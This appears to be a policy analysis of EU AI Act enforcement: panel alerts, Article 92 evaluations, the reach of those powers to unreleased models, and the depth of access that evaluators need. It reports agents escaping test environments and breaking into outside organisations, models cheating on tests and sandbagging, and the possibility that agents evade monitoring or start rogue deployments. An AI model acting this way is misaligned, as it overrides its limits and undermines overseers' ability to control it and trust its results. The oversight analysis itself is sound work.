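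The Article 51 ground does not require a model to be dangerous. It would be enough for the panel's compute specialists to estimate that a developer had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and had not told the Commission. This may be the more practical ground, because the panel can estimate training compute from public facts about chips and electricity, while evidence of a concrete risk is often held inside the company.

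An alert must include a point of contact for the provider, a description of the facts, the panel's reasons, and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information its members have gathered themselves. The standard is suspicion, so the panel does not have to prove its case.

An alert has to win a vote. The Panel Regulation requires a simple majority of all members, not just those voting, so 31 of 60 must vote yes, and abstaining or missing the vote has the same effect as voting no. The panel's rules of procedure could relax this requirement. Under Article 8, they are expected to cover voting "including through silence procedure", in which members who do not object by a deadline count as agreeing. It is unclear whether the panel could pass an alert this way. If it could, reaching 31 would be much easier, although a provider would complain about an alert that most members had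 not responded to.

The panel sends its alert to the AI Office through a secure interface and can correct or withdraw it there. Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to close it or use the Commission's powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand corrective measures. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks start when it receives the answer. Before using the Commission's powers, it must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board. If it uses them, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission on the measures.

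An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, which subjects its provider to heavier duties. Article 19 of the Panel Regulation does not list designation among the responses to an alert. Read literally, it would require the AI Office to close an alert that was convincing enough for the Commission to designate the model without further investigation. This is probably an oversight with no practical effect, since the Act itself provides for designation after an alert.

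Under Article 90, the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", which makes an investigation sound like the normal result, but a recital can help to interpret a provision without turning an option into a duty.

### Are the thresholds too high?

In both procedures, the panel deals with the provider through the AI Office, as it does with national authorities. The Office's obligations differ in each case.

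| | Help for a national authority | Panel's request for documents | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel members who must agree | None | 20 | 31 |
| Time limit for the AI Office | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Must it act if the case is sound? | Yes, the Commission must appoint a team | No | No |
| Must it give reasons for refusing? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must it tell the Board about a refusal? | No | Yes, in regular reports | No |

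The European Commission's stated reason for the majority rule is that an alert can have serious implications for a provider. An alert names a company and may start an investigation, and a leak could hurt the company before anyone had checked the facts. The majority rule stops a small group with a shared conviction, or a member with a hidden tie to a competitor, from issuing an alert alone. It also spares a safety unit of about 40 people a stream of weak alerts, each of which it would have to assess within two weeks. Finally, it gives an alert some political weight. Any 31 of the current members come from at least 12 countries, so no government could easily dismiss the alert as another country's campaign.

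One objection to the majority rule is that an alert would depend on the votes of members who specialize in other fields. If the members were spread evenly over their eight fields, each field would have seven or eight specialists, so an alert about biological weapons would need the support of more than 20 people who work on something else. Because of confidentiality, at most three members can read the documents that a provider has handed over, so at least 28 of the 31 votes would come from people who had not seen them. Conscientious scientists do not like to endorse a conclusion on evidence they cannot examine, so many would abstain, and abstentions count against the alert.

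The threshold for requesting documents is harder to defend than the one for alerts. A request for documents is not an accusation, and the AI Office checks whether it is necessary anyway. Yet the rapporteur must persuade 20 people, most of whom have full-time jobs elsewhere, just to find out whether a suspicion has any basis. The best argument for the rule is that it discourages requests that serve a member's research interests more than the task. A lower threshold, perhaps ten, would do that equally well.

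Some gatekeeping by the AI Office is unavoidable. The Commission has to defend any measure against a provider in court, and it would be strange if an advisory body could force it to open a case it expected to lose. But the AI Office is not a neutral judge of every alert. It may already have reviewed the same provider's safety documents and found them satisfactory, in which case the alert is also a criticism of its own work. It may be short of staff, or reluctant to start a dispute with an American company during trade talks. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in early October.

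The panel must do too much for what it gets in return. Even if a majority of its 60 independent scientists agree that a model poses a concrete risk to Europe, the AI Office can close the alert two weeks later without explaining why or telling the Board. The majority requirement and the AI Office's discretion would each be reasonable alone. Requiring the AI Office to give written reasons for closing an alert, with a copy to the Board, would be more useful than changing the majority requirement. The Panel Regulation doesn't prevent the AI Office from doing this voluntarily.

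Outside the formal route, members can raise a concern with the AI Office in a meeting or write an opinion on their own initiative, and the AI Office can investigate a model without any alert. The thresholds matter most when the AI Office does not want to act, which has not been the case so far in 2026.

### The summer incidents

The panel held its first meeting in July, shortly before the enforcement powers began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The same announcement named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to the AI Office's lead scientific post. The Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, also includes Abate. If he still holds both positions, he works for the office that assesses the panel's alerts, and it would be better for him not to vote on them.

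Two incidents that became public in July have dominated the panel's work since. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes both.

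On 31 July, Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission could do little, however, until its powers took effect on 2 August. Later that month it used them for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies.

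OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin writes that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) had made the requests public by 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out on 14 October that both models were still in testing, which may put the incidents outside the Act.

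### The special meeting and the panel's questions

Virkkunen opened the panel's special meeting on the same day as the dpa-AFX report. She told members that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one subject was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said the requests also covered external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

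She did not think the incidents had exposed a gap in the law. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that she said that Friday that the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents. Whether she is right depends partly on the dispute about testing, which the panel cannot resolve because it is a scientific body.

The meeting came at least ten weeks after the incidents became public. That was slow for a body whose job includes warning the Commission about systemic risk, though part of the delay fell in August and the Commission already knew about both incidents.

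After the meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the companies had to account for all instances in which models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. Asking about "all instances" was sensible because the public knew about two incidents from the companies' own disclosures, and regulators needed to know whether there were others.

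The Commission apparently asked these questions twice. The demands to the two companies were already public on the day of the special meeting, and Uuk's newsletter of 24 November describes a request for additional information that included the same questions. The request also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Monitoring had been on the agenda of the special meeting, so the members may well have suggested this addition, although the Commission has not attributed it to them.

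As far as the Commission has disclosed, none of this used the panel's formal power to request documents. The AI Office was already writing to the companies, and members added questions. That was much quicker than finding 20 signatures and waiting for an assessment, and it is the obvious way to work when the AI Office is cooperative. But members who helped write the questions for OpenAI and Anthropic have no clear right to see the answers. A rapporteur and two contributors have a right to read a provider's reply only under the formal procedure, in which the panel itself requests the information. The AI Office can show the replies to members who need them for a task, and it would be wasteful not to, since the specialists who helped write the questions are well placed to notice an evasive answer.

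### The meeting of 23 November

The panel first met in person on 23 November in Brussels, with some members online. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, explained where it needed scientific advice, and invited members to propose their own topics "for discussion with the AI Office". Members then discussed the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and sociotechnical risks, CBRN risks and loss of control.

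Almost six months after their appointment, members were still deciding what their first work should cover. The areas match the risks in the Commission's 2025 tender for technical assistance, except for evaluations, which apply to all of them. The panel's advice and the contractors' tests could therefore support each other, for example if members reviewed a benchmark before the Commission relied on it in a case.

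A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had since received replies from both companies and was assessing them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January.

### No published alert and no published rules

There is no public sign that the panel has issued a qualified alert, and it probably has not. The Commission's report on the November meeting mentions alerts only as one of the panel's functions, and its page on the panel lists none. The AI Office was already pursuing the most obvious candidates, and an alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have given it little new information.

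The absence of a published alert is only weak evidence that the panel has sent none, however, because neither the Act nor the Panel Regulation expressly requires anyone to publish one. The secretariat must publish the panel's "opinions or recommendations", but the Commission could argue that an alert is neither. If the panel had sent an alert in August and the AI Office had closed it, the public might never have heard about it.

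The panel's rules of procedure are missing too. Article 8 of the Panel Regulation requires the panel to adopt them and requires them to be public. The European Commission's page on the panel did not include them in early November, and the report on the meeting of 23 November does not mention their adoption. The other two advisory bodies have been quicker. The Advisory Forum adopted its rules on 16 November, and the Board endorsed a new set two days later, according to Uuk's newsletter.

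The panel could still vote on an alert without these rules, because the Panel Regulation sets the required majority. But the rules have to settle whether silence counts as consent, and they could also settle whether members who are testing the model concerned may vote, which is still an open question. It would be better to settle both questions before a particular company has an interest in the answer.

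## When the Commission may order an evaluation

The Commission can evaluate a model whether or not the panel has sent an alert about it. Article 92(1) of the Act allows evaluations on two grounds, to check whether a provider complies with the Act and to investigate systemic risk. The two grounds cover different models and have different conditions, so the Commission has to know which one it is using before it asks for access.

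### The compliance ground

Under Article 92(1)(a), the AI Office can evaluate any general-purpose AI model to assess whether its provider meets its obligations, but only if the information it has gathered through formal requests under Article 91 is insufficient. Inadequate documents that a provider volunteered do not meet this condition, so the Office has to send a formal request first.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those requests on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received a request.

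The Act does not define "insufficient". Failing to respond must count, or a provider could block an evaluation by ignoring the request. It is less clear whether a complete answer counts as insufficient when it leaves the Office unconvinced. For example, a provider might hand over every test it ran, all showing that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the Office suspects that the testers did not try very hard. Those tests cannot settle whether the model really refuses. Since the purpose of this ground is to assess compliance, the natural reading is that the Office may order an evaluation. The provider would object that the Office should have asked a follow-up question first, and that objection would be reasonable if one more document could have answered it.

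Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's FAQ. Until then, the Office has little compliance to assess for these models.

### The systemic-risk ground

Article 92(1)(b) lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks at Union level, but only in general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Office can evaluate such a model based on its capabilities alone, without first requesting documents or suspecting a breach.

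The Office may use this ground "in particular" after a qualified alert, so an alert is a typical reason for an evaluation but isn't required. The provision refers only to alerts about a concrete risk. An alert that a model meets the criteria for systemic risk leads to classification instead, and an evaluation could follow.

The panel can send an alert about a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, including a small one. But if the model does not count as posing systemic risk, the Office cannot investigate the danger under Article 92(1)(b), even if all 60 panel members voted for the alert. It would have to designate the model first or find an obligation the provider may have breached.

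The Office can evaluate a model with systemic risk on either ground. The systemic-risk ground is quicker because it needs no prior request, but it would be a poor basis for checking a copyright policy, for example.

### The steps before a test

| Step | Compulsory? | What the provider could contest |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Only for the compliance ground | That its answers were insufficient |
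| Consulting the Board | Yes | That the AI Office did not consult it |
| Structured dialogue | No | Very little |
| Request for access | Yes, if the AI Office needs more than public access | The ground, the reasons, the deadline and the extent of access |

The AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board before ordering an evaluation on either ground, but it does not need the Board's approval. Neither Article 92 nor the Proceedings Regulation sets a deadline for the Board's reply or lists what the Board must receive. A government that wanted to protect a national company could argue against an evaluation through the Board but could not veto it.

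If the Commission did not consult the Board, it would risk having its decision annulled, because EU courts can annul a measure for breach of an essential procedural requirement. In *Roquette Frères v Council* (1980), the Court of Justice annulled a regulation because the Council had not obtained the European Parliament's opinion. A provider would find it much harder to show that a consultation took place but was perfunctory, because its right to see the file under Article 8(5) of the European Commission's Proceedings Regulation does not extend to the Board's correspondence and internal documents.

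Before requesting access, the Office may start a structured dialogue under Article 92(7) to learn more about the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risk and its other procedures for reducing such risks. The provider cannot insist on a dialogue, but would usually want one because it is the provider's best chance to persuade the Office that an evaluation is unnecessary or that a narrower one would do. Article 101 does not list declining the invitation among the grounds for a fine, but the invitation restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose one.

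The request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to provide access. Under the Proceedings Regulation, a decision requesting access must also specify the technical means and conditions.

The duty to give reasons is the provider's most useful protection. If the Commission relies on the compliance ground, its decision should explain which obligation is in doubt and why the documents do not resolve the doubt. If it relies on systemic risk, the decision should at least identify the risk. Without these reasons, neither the provider nor a court could judge whether the requested access suits its purpose.

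A provider can ask for an extension before the deadline expires, giving reasons, and the Commission considers how the delay would affect its investigation. But the regulation gives the provider no formal right to comment on a planned evaluation, only to submit written observations later if the Commission issues preliminary findings.

The provider can also ask the EU courts to annul the access decision. Under the Treaty, bringing a case does not suspend the decision unless the court orders it, so the provider would normally have to give access while the case is pending. The limitation period for fines stops while a Commission decision is before the Court, so the provider could not avoid a fine by waiting for that period to expire during the case.

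The Commission can take all these steps before it opens formal proceedings against a provider, as Article 5(2) of the regulation confirms. It might therefore use an evaluation to decide whether it has a case.

### Does the power reach unreleased models?

The most capable model a company has is often one that it has not released. The argument that the Commission cannot evaluate such a model has four premises:

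1. Article 92 covers only general-purpose AI models, as the Act defines them.
2. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".
3. A company that uses a model only internally has not placed it on the market.
4. Article 2 separately exempts scientific research and pre-market testing from the whole Act.

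Article 92 covers only models that meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model. The article uses that term throughout, and the definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. The Commission cannot use the article to evaluate a model outside the definition, however dangerous the model is.

**The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they are on the market.** An unreleased model used to screen job applicants is not excluded, because recruitment is not one of those activities.

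The wording is less clear when a company uses an unreleased model to build its successor. Read literally, the exclusion applies because the model is "used for" development activities. But the phrase may be meant to cover only models that are still under development themselves, as the word "prototyping" suggests. The literal reading would exclude the use that worries many safety researchers most.

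The weakest premise is that internal use is not placing on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, examines the Act's definitions. Placing on the market means first making a model available on the Union market, and making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free. The Act does not define commercial activity, so Pistillo turns to other EU law, including a 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation. There the phrase includes use in a trader's own business, and on that reading a company can supply a model to itself.

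The Commission takes a similar but more limited view. Its July 2025 guidelines, whose examples Freshfields lists, count internal use of a model as placing it on the market when a product or service for others depends on that use, or when the use affects people's rights. Under Recital 97 of the Act, the duties should not apply to other purely internal uses.

There are good arguments against treating a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market. The Act has a separate term, "putting into service", which expressly includes supplying something for one's own use, but it applies only to AI systems. Article 2 covers providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Legislators could have extended the term to models and did not. Recital 97 cannot extend the Act, but the recital would make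 little sense if internal use could never trigger the duties. The Commission's reading is therefore defensible for the two cases in its guidelines, though not for every internal use.

**Article 2 contains two exemptions for research and testing.** Article 2(6) covers models that a company has specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Few commercial models would qualify, because their developers mean to sell them. Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle, because it excludes any research, testing or development activity on a model before it is on the market or in service.

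Pistillo reconciles the provisions by drawing the line at internal deployment. Research and testing before that point are arguably outside the Act, but deploying a model internally could bring it within the Act, at least where the model is part of an AI system. Pistillo treats the whole question as open.

### Duties during development

Some of the Act's duties begin before release, which supports the Commission's position. Providers must assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, and they may learn this in the middle of training.

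The Commission's guidelines treat a model's life cycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The duties therefore apply from the start of pre-training and throughout later development, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025).

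These duties do not prove that the Commission can test an unreleased model. They apply throughout the life cycle of a general-purpose model, and a model that never reaches the market may never count as one. A provider could accept that it must assess risks during training and still argue that the Commission can check its work only after release. That reading fits the definition, but it makes the duty to notify during training seem odd, since the Commission would learn about a dangerous model and then have to wait until its release to evaluate it.

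The life cycle matters more in practice for updated versions. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider develops from the same large pre-training run belongs to the same model, before or after release. If a company has released one version, an unreleased version from the same run is therefore part of a model already on the market, and the Commission has a good argument that it can evaluate both. This argument does not cover a model from a new pre-training run.

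The Commission's reading of the Act does not bind a court. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although it will base its enforcement on its own reading.

### The October dispute

After the summer incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, legal experts contested the Commission's power to investigate. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, names only one of them, Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish firm William Fry. He said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters had not foreseen agents escaping from tests. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

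An anonymous official, not a named lawyer, made the Commission's case there, saying, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison helps explain why the Commission wants the power, but it is weaker evidence that the Act grants it. Article 2(8) has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but none for tests that cause harm outside the laboratory. The Act defines testing in real world conditions as testing an AI system for its intended purpose, and attacking other companies was not the intended purpose of these agents. Scannell is probably right that an escape does not place a model on the market, because nobody has supplied the model to anyone.

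By December, people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, Stanciuc reports. This theory is stronger because it relies on a duty that expressly covers development, but it still holds only if that duty applies to the model involved.

Much of this dispute concerns whether the Commission can penalise the companies for what happened during tests, which is a separate question from whether it can evaluate the models now. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic's three escapes involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.7 to the public. Article 2(8) exempts testing activity before release but not a model that is now on the market, so the Commission could evaluate Opus 4.7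 today even if its escape happened while the exemption applied. The unreleased model is a harder case because the exemption may still cover it.

### Three cases

The provider of a released model may answer a request for information but leave out how its testers tried to get round the safeguards. The Commission could then order an evaluation to assess compliance, provided the AI Office consults the Board and explains what is missing. An evaluation makes sense in this case because only a test can show whether the safeguards work. It would make much less sense if the provider had only failed to write a copyright policy, because the Commission can establish that from the file and the provider could fairly call a demand for access to the model disproportionate.

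It is harder to say whether the Commission may order an evaluation of an unreleased model that a company uses internally, and the answer depends on what the company does with it. Companies often use models internally for a long time before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and that Anthropic used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially" before releasing it.

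- If the company is only testing a model from a new pre-training run, the Commission should not expect to get access, and its own official has said it will not enforce at that stage.
- If the model handles customer complaints or screens job applicants in the EU, the guidelines support an evaluation.
- If the model sits inside a product on the EU market, Recital 97 treats it as placed on the market too. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this a legal fiction and notes that the Commission did not clarify its limits.
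- If engineers use the model to write code and train its successor, the outcome is uncertain. The Commission could call this essential to the company's products, and the company could answer that it is development, which the definition excludes.

A company could also keep an internal model away from its staff in the EU and argue that it has not made the model available on the Union market. Pistillo considers it unclear how far "in the Union" extends for internal systems. The Commission would do better to start with a structured dialogue or a voluntary arrangement than to make its first access decision depend on this point.

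The third case is an open-weight model that is highly capable but took less than 10^25 operations to train. The AI Office cannot investigate systemic risk in it until the Commission has designated it as a model with systemic risk. The Office can still use the compliance ground, but it is of little use here. If the licence is genuinely open and the provider does not monetise the model, the provider is exempt from most documentation duties. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, but the Office has no reason to test whether the model helps with biological weapons when checking either one.

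The Commission would therefore have to designate the model first, which requires evidence of high capability. This evidence is fairly easy to get for an open-weight model, because the Office or its contractors can download the weights and run their own tests without using any power under Article 92. Designation would also end the open-source exemptions and require the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks itself. The provider could contest the decision or, after six months, request a reassessment.

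A closed model below the threshold would be harder to assess. The Office could test it only as an ordinary customer would, with the safeguards on, and might never gather enough evidence to designate it. Without that evidence, the Commission could not use its power to look inside the model.

### No publicly known evaluation

There is no public record of an evaluation under Article 92 by early December 2026. The Commission has ruled one out so far for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information". The evidence is weaker for other providers, because neither Article 92 nor the Proceedings Regulation requires the Commission to announce an evaluation, so it could be testing a model confidentially.

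By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. These tests do not appear to be evaluations under the Act. Article 92 gives the power to evaluate to the AI Office and the experts whom the Commission appoints, and nothing public suggests that the Commission has appointed ENISA. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic had offered the agency access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission's powers began, so the arrangement seems to be voluntary.

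If the Commission finds the two companies' replies to its formal requests insufficient, the condition for ordering a compliance evaluation of their released models will be met. It has already been able to order an evaluation of any of those models that pose systemic risk since August.

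## How much access to the model the experts get

Once the Commission has a ground for evaluating a model, it has to decide how much access to give its evaluators, which the Act mostly leaves open. Article 92(3), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the Commission to request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another. Businesses that build products on a model normally use an API to send it text and get an answer back.

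Under Article 2 of the European Commission's Proceedings Regulation, access may go beyond APIs and source code to include "internal access", the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It may also include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", and is not limited to that.

### Limits on the list

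Access "may include" the items on this list, but the provider owes only what the Commission's access decision specifies. An expert who later finds that a test needs something else can ask the provider for it, but if the provider refuses, the Commission has to adopt another decision.

The access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". For example, to find out whether a chatbot's filters stop requests for help with a nerve agent, the Commission needs to use the chatbot with the filters on and off, but it would struggle to justify also asking for the weights. The software industry wanted the stricter word "necessary". But proportionality, a general principle of EU law, binds the Commission anyway, as does Article 78 of the Act, which limits it to "strictly necessary" data.

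The right of access belongs to the Commission. Article 2 refers throughout to the Commission's access, and experts share it only until their appointment ends. The Commission can also give an expert less access than it obtains itself, for example by having its own staff run the model and sending the expert only the transcripts.

A panel member who has not been appointed to evaluate a model has no right to access it, and can at most try to obtain documents through the panel's own procedure. A university researcher who suspects a model is dangerous also has no right of access under Article 92, and has to test the model as an ordinary customer would.

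### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the expert can do | A question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | Send prompts in bulk and read the answers | How often does the model help with a dangerous request? | Whether a refusal or low score hides an ability |
| Internal access | Use versions or tools available only inside the company | What can an unreleased version do? | Anything the company's own tools do not record |
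| Source code | Read the programs that train and run the model | Are the filters connected as the provider described? | What the model learned in training |
| Weights | Run, retrain and dissect the model | What can the model do once further training has removed its refusals? | How the company monitors its users |
| Hosting infrastructure | Examine the servers and their security | Could someone steal the weights? | What the model knows |
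| System state | Read and alter the model's internal values during a run | Does the model behave differently when it recognises a test? | How often this matters in ordinary use |

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines "internal access", so the middle column in that row is a guess. Employee-level access could include any of these, depending on the company.

Researchers usually classify access by how much of the model evaluators can see, rather than by how they connect to it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs; grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the internals; and white-box access, which gives full access to them. A provider can offer any of these through an API, because the API can return internal values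 while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A rule that evaluators should use an API first could therefore give them very little access or a great deal.

A model may score badly on a test of hacking skills through an ordinary API because it lacks the skills, because its training taught it to refuse, because a separate filter blocked the answer, or because it is deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Experts with ordinary black-box access cannot reliably tell which explanation is right. Black-box access becomes much more useful if the provider switches off the filters, supplies a version without refusal training and shows the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it writes before its answer.

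Black-box testing cannot cover every possible input. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, an evaluator who does not know the phrase will probably never trigger the misbehavior. Charnock and colleagues call black-box methods unreliable for detecting such backdoors, and think that even the full training data would not make up for the lack of white-box access in detecting them.

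Grey-box access can let evaluators see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce a given piece of text. If a model gives a particular dangerous short answer once in 10,000 attempts on average, an evaluator needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can find the likelihood of that answer in a single query. This works much less well for long tasks, because a model can complete them in many ways.

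Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the evaluator's own examples. If a few hundred harmless examples of following instructions are enough to make a model explain how to break into a network, the model already had the knowledge. But the evaluator has to show that the examples did not teach the skill, because a provider would object that they did.

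White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the model would change the output. Evaluators can use gradients to search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards. They can also change values inside the network and observe the effect, for example by suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. According to Charnock and colleagues, experiments on open-weight models show that such methods find harmful behaviour that testing without internal access misses, but no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026. The Commission can therefore demand a depth of access that had no public precedent at that time.

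Source code is the only example of access the Act gives beyond APIs. It shows how a company trains and serves its model, but it is one of the less informative items about capabilities because what the model learned is in the weights. BSA (2026), a lobby group for software companies whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, wanted the reference to source code removed because it saw no added value in it. That is mostly right for capability tests, but the code and the records around it could help experts check a provider's figure for its training compute, or whether a filter described in its safety documents is connected to the product.

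Access to the hosting infrastructure is more relevant to incidents like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Prompting a model won't show whether a company's test servers had an open route to the internet. But BSA pointed out that many models run on other companies' cloud platforms, where the provider may have no authority to let an inspector in, and that an open-weight model may run on thousands of machines unknown to its developer. It proposed a separate procedure for approaching the hosting company. The final regulation has no such procedure, and Article 92 is addressed only to the provider, so the Commission may need the cloud company's cooperation.

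### How deeper access changed the findings

Most of the public evidence comes from the non-profit evaluator METR and goes back to its work on OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. METR had three weeks with the model before release. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* reports that METR found o3 trying to exploit or bypass the tests in about 1–2% of cases. METR also warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected deliberate underperformance without access to the model's internal reasoning, so a low score from o3 would have offered little reassurance.

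A few months later METR tested GPT-5, this time with access to its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), automated review of that reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude, at least tentatively, that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR had left that question open for o3. OpenAI's answers to a checklist also made METR more confident in its measurements. The two evaluations are not a controlled comparison, because both the model and METR's methods had changed.

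In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR still more access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR received the final model, its raw chain of thought and a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating, which included extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

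| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An evaluator who saw only an automatic scorer's pass marks could have reported the last figure in good faith. But even unusually open access to the model could not make up for the weakness in METR's test tasks, so METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust.

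METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model misbehaving fairly openly. If later models appear to misbehave less, they may have improved or may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which with this sort of access in a traditional evaluation before release, because doing so "requires deep access to internal systems". This is a good argument for including infrastructure and employee-level access on the Commission's list.

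METR had come closer to that kind of access in an earlier pilot, by agreement with the companies. From 16 February to 16 March 2026, it assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal models with their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made one highly robust. The finding on opportunity depended on facts about each company's safeguards, which METR could not have learned by prompting the models.

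METR wrote all of these accounts of its own work, and it has an interest in deeper access. Its argument is still convincing because its reasons are concrete and the open-weight experiments support the same conclusion.

A chain of thought is useful evidence only if the provider has not trained the model to make it look good. METR credited OpenAI with refraining from such training. An expert working for the Commission would need to know whether a provider had also avoided it, so a request for the raw reasoning should come with a request for information about how the provider trained the model.

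### Speed, constraints and deadlines

Deep access to a model may be useless if it is slow. Suppose an expert tests an agent on 200 tasks, with 10 attempts at each, and every attempt uses 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The whole test uses 4 billion tokens. If the provider allows 50 parallel streams of 100 tokens a second each, the total is 5,000 tokens a second, and the test takes just over nine days.

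| Parallel streams | Tokens per second in each | Time for one attempt | Time for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 50 | 100 | 5.6 hours | 9.3 days |
| 10 | 100 | 5.6 hours | 46 days |
| 50 | 20 | 28 hours | 46 days |

With a rate limit of 10 streams, or a slow connection for each of the 50, the test would take more than six weeks instead of nine days. Finishing in nine days under that limit would mean cutting the test from 10 attempts per task to two. If the model succeeds at a task once in 20 tries on average, the chance of seeing at least one success would fall from 40% to 10%. The shorter test is therefore more likely to miss an ability that someone attacking a network could use by trying repeatedly.

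Throughput is the total number of tokens per second, while latency is the wait before each response. Agents work in many short steps, so the waits add up. If each attempt in the 50-stream example involved 1,000 calls to the model and each call waited an extra 10 seconds, the test would take about four and a half days longer. The estimates also leave out the time the agent's tools take, and a mistake in the test software could force the expert to start again.

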